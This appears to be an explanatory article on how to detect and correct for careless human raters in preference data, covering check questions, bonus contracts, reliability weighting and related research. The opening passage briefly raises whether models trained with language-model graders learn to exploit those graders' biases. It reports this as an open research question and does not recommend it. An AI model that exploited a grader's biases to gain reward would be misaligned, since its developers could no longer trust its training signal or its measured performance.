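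The amount of error in a grader's judgments did not fully predict the training outcome. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76 with the leading models (1 is perfect), and using it as the grader produced some of the best results. Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, but a copy of itself got worse when trained with it as the grader. LFM2 24B scored only 0.54, yet an eight-billion-parameter model trained with it still improved on the harder medical tasks, while a smaller one fell well below its starting level.

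Plesner and colleagues did not investigate which kinds of error caused the failures or run a dedicated test of whether the trained models had learned to exploit their graders' biases. Their reference judges were also language models, which may share some of those biases. Two human experts checked 50 of one judge's medical verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample.

A good final score does not prove the rewards were informative. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a mathematics model improved after training on completely random rewards. Later researchers attributed the improvement to a side effect of the training algorithm and to test questions the model had already seen.

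## Raising the share of careful reading and correcting for the rest

A developer who suspects that many raters skim can try to get more of them to read carefully, or can accept the labels and adjust for the skimming afterwards. Either way, it matters how the skimmers choose, because a method that removes raters who guess may keep every rater who judges by response length.

### Check questions

A check question is a pair whose better answer the developer already knows, hidden among ordinary pairs. Reading carefully takes an extra $0.875 of the rater's time per pair. If one pair in 20 is a check, the earlier cost inequality implies that passing it must be worth more than $43.75 to the rater to make up for that time.

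Paying that sum for every passed check would be wasteful, because guessers pass half of them. For a batch of 400 pairs with 20 checks, a careful reader could expect $787.50 for work that takes $400 of time, and a guesser could expect $437.50 for almost no work. A single bonus for passing at least 15 of the 20 checks is cheaper. A careful reader passes that many 98.9% of the time and a guesser 2.1%, so a bonus of about $362 covers the $350 that reading the batch costs.

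The developer can also drop every rater who falls below the bar. If one rater in five always reads and the rest always guess, 92% of those who pass are careful readers, and a majority vote of five raters who pass is right 98.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% without the filter. Only about a fifth of raters pass, so the developer has to recruit about five for each one kept.

The filter works much less well on skimmers who use a cue, such as length. If the longer answer is better in 70% of the checks, raters who always choose the longer answer pass 42% of the time, and only 37% of the raters who pass are careful readers. The developer can fix this by choosing checks in which the shorter answer is better half the time, so that raters who go by length do no better than guessers. Choosing checks in which model A's answer is better half the time and model B's the other half does the same for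 raters who always favour A.

These figures assume that a rater reads either everything or nothing. A rater who cares only about money and can choose how many pairs to read will read just enough to pass comfortably. With the $362 bonus, the most profitable choice is to read about 83% of the pairs and guess on the rest. Doubling the bonus raises that share only to about 93%.

### Choosing good checks

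*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for check questions. The answer must be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a close question is weak evidence that the rater was careless. The question must also look like the ordinary pairs, or raters will answer only the checks carefully. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred check questions, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

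To find such pairs, the researchers used a reward model to score every pair in six preference datasets and kept those where the model was most confident. Among the most confident 10% of pairs, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most datasets. They suggest having experts check this shortlist before using it.

They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific to compare checks from the reward model's shortlist with ordinary attention checks that told annotators which option to select. For each kind, they compared annotators who passed every check with those who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger for the shortlist checks, so these better distinguished good annotators from bad ones, probably because an annotator can follow a plain instruction without comparing two answers.

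The researchers say the realistic checks influenced annotators' behaviour more strongly. The comparison also fits a simpler explanation, that the checks sorted annotators without changing how they worked.

Selecting checks by a reward model's confidence may produce pairs that raters can judge correctly at a glance. If the model has learned to favour long answers, its shortlist will contain many pairs in which the longer answer is better, and raters who just pick the longer answer will pass. The experts who review the shortlist would need to look for pairs in which the obvious cue favours the worse answer.

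### When careful raters disagree

Many preference pairs have no answer certain enough for a check. The usual alternative is to have an expert relabel some of a rater's pairs and see how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show that this works badly when tastes differ. (Shang Liu is the first author of both papers.)

Suppose careful raters split 70–30 on every pair, and the expert's own choice is a draw from the same spread of opinion. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, because

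$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. A rater who reads four pairs in five agrees 56.4% of the time. To tell that rater from one who reads everything, with a 5% chance of error either way, the expert would have to relabel about 10,000 pairs.

The problem is smaller in real datasets, which also contain clearer pairs. The researchers calculated a lower limit on the error for four datasets, assuming an inspector who knew exactly how the whole population would split on each pair. Even with that knowledge, the inspector needed between 100 and 500 labels per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level in three of the datasets. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert who inspects several hundred of them might as well do the labelling.

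The paper proposes showing some pairs to the same rater twice. A careful rater should usually make the same choice again, whatever their taste, while a guesser repeats a choice half the time. If careful raters repeat their choices 95% of the time, a rater who reads four pairs in five and guesses on the rest repeats theirs 86% of the time. About 107 repeated pairs are then enough to tell these two raters apart with the same 5% chance of error.

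This method detects guessing but not other kinds of skimming, because it treats a careless label as a coin toss. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always picks model A's, is perfectly consistent and would look more careful than someone who reads both answers. A rater who guessed can also look consistent by remembering the pair and repeating the guess. Swapping the two answers on the second showing would at least expose raters who always click the left-hand one.

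### All-or-nothing bonuses and pay by score

Both papers by Liu's group also examine which kind of contract gets the most out of a limited number of checks. They compare the developer's outcome with what it would be if the developer could observe effort directly. Raters in the models dislike risk, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept the chance that a careful rater fails a check through bad luck.

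With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. It shrinks this slowly because raters respond to the extra accuracy from more checks by reducing their effort until they are only just above the bar, as in the example where a rater reads 83% of the pairs, so some risk of failing remains. If a rater stayed well above the bar, that risk would fall exponentially as $n$ grew.

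If pay rises in proportion to the rater's score, the loss shrinks as $1/n$, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract improves on that rate. Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss to about 25% of its former size with proportional pay, and to about 42% with an all-or-nothing bonus.

Proportional pay can be expensive in practice, which these rates do not show. In the earlier example, paying $43.75 per passed check costs $787.50 for each careful reader, whose time is worth $400. The developer could lower the cost to $400 only by charging each rater $387.50 to take part. If base pay cannot fall below zero, the all-or-nothing bonus may be cheaper despite its slower rate.

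### Bonuses for agreeing with the majority

A developer with no known answers to check raters against might pay them for agreeing with each other. In a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall analyse this idea for votes in blockchain projects, some of which have considered paying people who vote with the majority or fining those who don't. They assume that everyone initially believes option A is right with probability $\pi > 1/2$, that anyone who pays a cost $k$ learns the right answer for certain, and that people care only about money.

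If all the others investigate, they all vote for the right answer. Someone who does not investigate will vote for A and match them with probability $\pi$. A bonus $b$ therefore makes investigating worthwhile only if

$$b - k \ge \pi b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b \ge \frac{k}{1-\pi}$$

The developer has to pay a larger bonus when the shared prior is stronger. With a reading cost of $0.875, the bonus must be at least $1.75 per pair when the two answers are equally likely to be better, $2.92 when A is better 70% of the time, and $17.50 when A is better 95% of the time. In the post's example, where the organisers do not know each person's costs, the cheapest scheme pays three voters $71.50 to cover costs of $23.

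Like the unanimity bonus discussed earlier, a majority bonus always has another equilibrium in which nobody investigates. Suppose A is better in 70% of pairs and all the other raters choose A every time. A careful reader with $q = 0.9$ would choose A on 66% of pairs and lose the bonus on the other 34%. The skimmers would collect it on every pair, so the payment would discourage reading. At best, a majority bonus deters guessing when most other raters already read.

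Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, try to design payments without this flaw. They use a principal–agent model, in which one party pays another whose effort it cannot see. The rater chooses both how hard to work and whether to report the result truthfully. They list three properties that a good payment scheme should have. The name of one, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", indicates that raters should not be able to settle into answering without information. They hope to prove that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, has all three properties. Until there is a proof, it is a research proposal that developers can't rely on.

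### Weighting raters by their reliability

The standard method for weighting raters' votes by their estimated reliability dates from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. It estimates both the right answers and the raters' reliability, using each estimate to improve the other.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs. Ann reads every pair and is right 90% of the time. Ben and Cal each read a quarter of the pairs and guess on the rest, so they are right 60% of the time. The developer knows none of this and sees only the votes:

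| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Ann disagrees with the other two | 18 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 24 |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 24 |

The method starts from the majority vote. Ann agrees with the majority on 82 pairs, and Ben and Cal on 76 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 82%, 76% and 76%.

The next step is to use these estimates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. If a rater is right with probability $p$, their vote adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log odds of the answer they chose. This assumes that A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater is equally accurate in both cases. Ann's vote adds 1.52, and Ben's and Cal's add 1.15 each. When Ben and Cal both vote against Ann, they outweigh her, but the chance that they are right is only 69%.

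The method then re-estimates each rater's accuracy, counting that 69% as 0.69 of a right answer for Ben and Cal and 0.31 for Ann. Ann's estimate falls to 78%, but Ben's and Cal's fall further, to 70%. After several repeats of the two steps, the method rates Ann's answer as more likely to be right when Ben and Cal both disagree with her. The estimates eventually settle at their true values of 90%, 60% and 60%. Ann's vote then has a weight of 2.20 and the others' 0.41 each, so her vote decides every pair. The labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the majority vote.

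The full version estimates how often each rater chooses A when A is better and how often they choose A when B is better. Someone who always chooses A has the same rate in both cases, so their vote gets no weight. The method can therefore handle a minority of raters who share a prior. But if such raters outnumber the others on every pair, the starting majority is always A, and the method may never label B as better even when it is.

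A shared cue is more dangerous. Suppose Ben and Cal always pick the longer answer, which is the better one 65% of the time. They agree with each other on every pair, and Ann agrees with them on 62%. The method then estimates that Ben and Cal are right 100% of the time and Ann 62%, because it assumes that each rater makes errors independently, while Ben and Cal make the same ones. The resulting labels always favor the longer answer, so they are right 65% of the time, although Ann's alone would have been right 90% of the time. Check questions could reveal the mistake, because Ann would pass more of them.

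*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with Dawid–Skene in simulations where raters scored the output of several AI systems. The table converts the methods' squared errors into the typical error in a system's score, in points out of 100.

| Simulated raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial raters | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 40% adversarial | 9.2 | 5.9 |
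| 40% too lenient | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Weighting helped most when many raters were unreliable. The lenient raters are most like skimmers with a shared prior, since they all err in the same direction. They never made up more than 40% of the group, so the simulations don't cover the case where most raters share an error. The researchers acknowledge that correlated biases may violate the method's assumptions.

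Better labels made little difference to rankings. With 40% adversarial raters, majority voting ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for Dawid–Skene. On MT-Bench, a real dataset with 65 annotators, Bonagiri and colleagues used their own variant of Dawid–Skene, which keeps the estimated probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no labels. This variant raised one model's score from 0.478 to 0.622 but left the order of the six models unchanged.

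All these methods need raters whose work overlaps, so they cannot help when each pair has only one label.

### Moving the threshold

If the developer knows how strongly skimmers lean towards A, it can require more than a simple majority before declaring A better. In the earlier group with one careful reader in five, where every skimmer chooses A, A gets 98% of the votes on average when it is better and 82% when B is better. A 92.5% share for A is equally likely in both cases, so the developer should choose A above that share and B below it.

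| Raters per pair | Votes A needs | Right when A is better | Right when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| 25 | 24 | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 93 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With five raters and an ordinary majority, the figures were 99.99% and 4.4%. Adding raters now improves accuracy in both cases.

This correction suits a shared prior of known strength and is sensitive to errors in that strength. Suppose skimmers choose A only 90% of the time. When A is better, it then averages 90% of the votes, which is below the threshold, and a group of 100 raters correctly picks A only 21% of the time. Xing's non-identification result showed that the strength of the lean cannot be estimated from ordinary labels, so the developer needs check pairs on which B is known to be better. With 500 votes on such pairs, the developer could estimate A's share of the votes when B is better, here 82%,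 to within about three percentage points.

The lean may also differ between kinds of pair. For example, raters might recognise model A easily in long answers but hardly at all in short ones. Each kind would then need its own threshold.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that works even if the developer doesn't know the lean. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

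Suppose that for the same group of raters, A is better in 70% of pairs, and the raters know that A gets 98% of the votes when it is better and 82% when it is not. A skimmer who thinks A is 70% likely to be better predicts that it will get 93% of the votes. A careful reader who has found B better predicts 85%. When B is better, the average prediction for A is about 92%, but A gets only 82%. B gets more votes than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it. When A is better, the average prediction is about 94% and A gets 98%, so the rule selects A.

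The rule works here because careful readers can tell that most other raters will miss what they have found, so it can correct a prior even when most raters share it. It should also correct for a shared cue if enough people know that others rely on that cue.

But the rule works only if skimmers make sensible predictions too. If they predict that A will get 80% of the votes instead of 93%, the average prediction when B is better falls to 81%. A's 82% of the vote is then higher than predicted, so the rule wrongly selects A. People who underestimate how many others share their habits could easily make a mistake of that size. Asking for predictions also adds a question to every pair, and a rater in a hurry may answer it carelessly. With five raters, chance variation in the vote would often be larger than the gap between the votes and the predictions.

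### Judging users by the models they prefer

Product users write their own prompts, so a developer cannot easily give them check questions or ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user answers from two models, one of which is known to be stronger. If careful people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ does so with probability

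$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 for a fully attentive user and 0 for a guesser (it is not Xing's $\eta$). With $\mu = 0.74$, an attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 and a guesser about 25 times. If the developer keeps only users who pick it at least 31 times, about 98% of attentive users and 6% of guessers remain.

The method needs an outside estimate of $\mu$, because fully attentive users with $\mu = 0.6$ produce the same votes as users with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs, but when $\mu$ is 0.74, 30 pairs would leave a standard error of about eight percentage points, a third of the 24-point advantage from which the developer infers attentiveness. Ranking users by attentiveness is safer, because an error in $\mu$ doesn't change their order.

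To test the idea, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, choosing according to a reward model when attentive and at random otherwise. They trained one language model on all the labels and another on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across two datasets and two mixes of users, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model by one to six percentage points.

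In one set of tests they varied the gap between the two models:

| Chance that the stronger model wins | Win rate with all users | After filtering | If true attentiveness were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, attentive users and guessers both choose each model half the time, so filtering can't separate the two groups.

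The simulated users either judged well or guessed, so the tests do not cover other kinds of skimming. A user who always chooses the stronger model because of its reputation would rank as the most attentive. So would a user who picks the longer answer, if the stronger model writes longer answers. The filter would keep these users and discard some of those who noticed when the weaker model did better. Hiding the models' names would reduce the influence of reputation but not of length.

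### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

The methods so far mostly judge raters. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, judge each comparison separately. They ask a language model how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking to a first impression or ignoring how small a sample is. They then set the Bradley–Terry multiplier for that comparison to

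$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability of bias, $\theta$ is the point at which the weight falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a multiplier of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The second choice then has about one twentieth as much influence on the scores when training starts.

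The estimate applies to the rater's answer rather than to the question, so a careful rater's correct answer keeps its full weight even when the question misleads most people. Rejecting every answer to a misleading question would discard these correct labels too.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions written to provoke biases. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and usually marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They report that models trained with the adjustment chose the sound answer more often than models trained without it, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

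The method targets shared errors that majority voting would reinforce, including those of skimmers who follow a misleading cue. How well it works depends on how well the language model recognises these errors. Suppose biased labels outnumber sound ones three to one, and the language model assigns each label one of the two weights above. The sound answer then outweighs the biased one only if the model assigns the correct weight more than 78% of the time.

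The questions in these tests also have known right answers and well-studied errors. A preference for a confident tone or a famous model's style is harder to classify, and the judging language model may share it. A random guess that happens to pick the sound answer looks like a careful choice.

### More raters or more pairs

With a fixed budget, a developer must choose between labelling many pairs once and fewer pairs several times. If skimmers guess and the labels are for training, labelling more pairs is usually better. Suppose the budget covers 5,000 labels and $c = 0.2$. The developer could label 5,000 pairs once, and each label would be right 58% of the time. Or it could collect five labels on each of 1,000 pairs, and each majority would be right 64.7% of the time. For learning which kind of answer is better, the 1,000 majority labels are only as useful as about 3,500 single labels, because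 taking the majority discards the vote margin. Keeping all five votes avoids that loss, but the reward model still has fewer different pairs to learn from.

Evaluation can call for a different balance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology of how many people should rate each item in a test of AI models. The researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive content. They then compared two models, one made worse by a known amount, under thousands of ways of dividing a budget.

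The Decoder reports that researchers found the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for a repeatable comparison, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring how often a model matches the majority, while fewer items with many more raters each worked better for measuring whether it reproduces the spread of opinion.

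If people split 60–40 on an item, the share observed with five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to estimate the true split well. With 25 raters, the standard error falls to 10 points. The reported finding that three to five raters are too few therefore applies mainly to measuring disagreement, and is not a reason to assign ten raters to every training pair.

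Neither choice removes a shared prior or cue, but a few overlapping labels help show how raters behave. A developer could have most pairs labeled once and give a small random sample to many raters, with check questions mixed in, to estimate each rater's reliability and any bias they share.

Paying for more careful reading may do more than either. Suppose raters earn $1 a pair and, as in the first example, can also win a $362 bonus for every 400 pairs. The bonus leads them to read 83% of the time and raises the average cost to about $1.81 a pair. After setting aside the checks, $5,000 then buys roughly 2,600 usable labels, about half as many as before, but each label is right 83% of the time instead of 58%. If the skimmers guess, matching the information these labels give about which kind of answer is better would take more than 45,000 of the cheaper ones.
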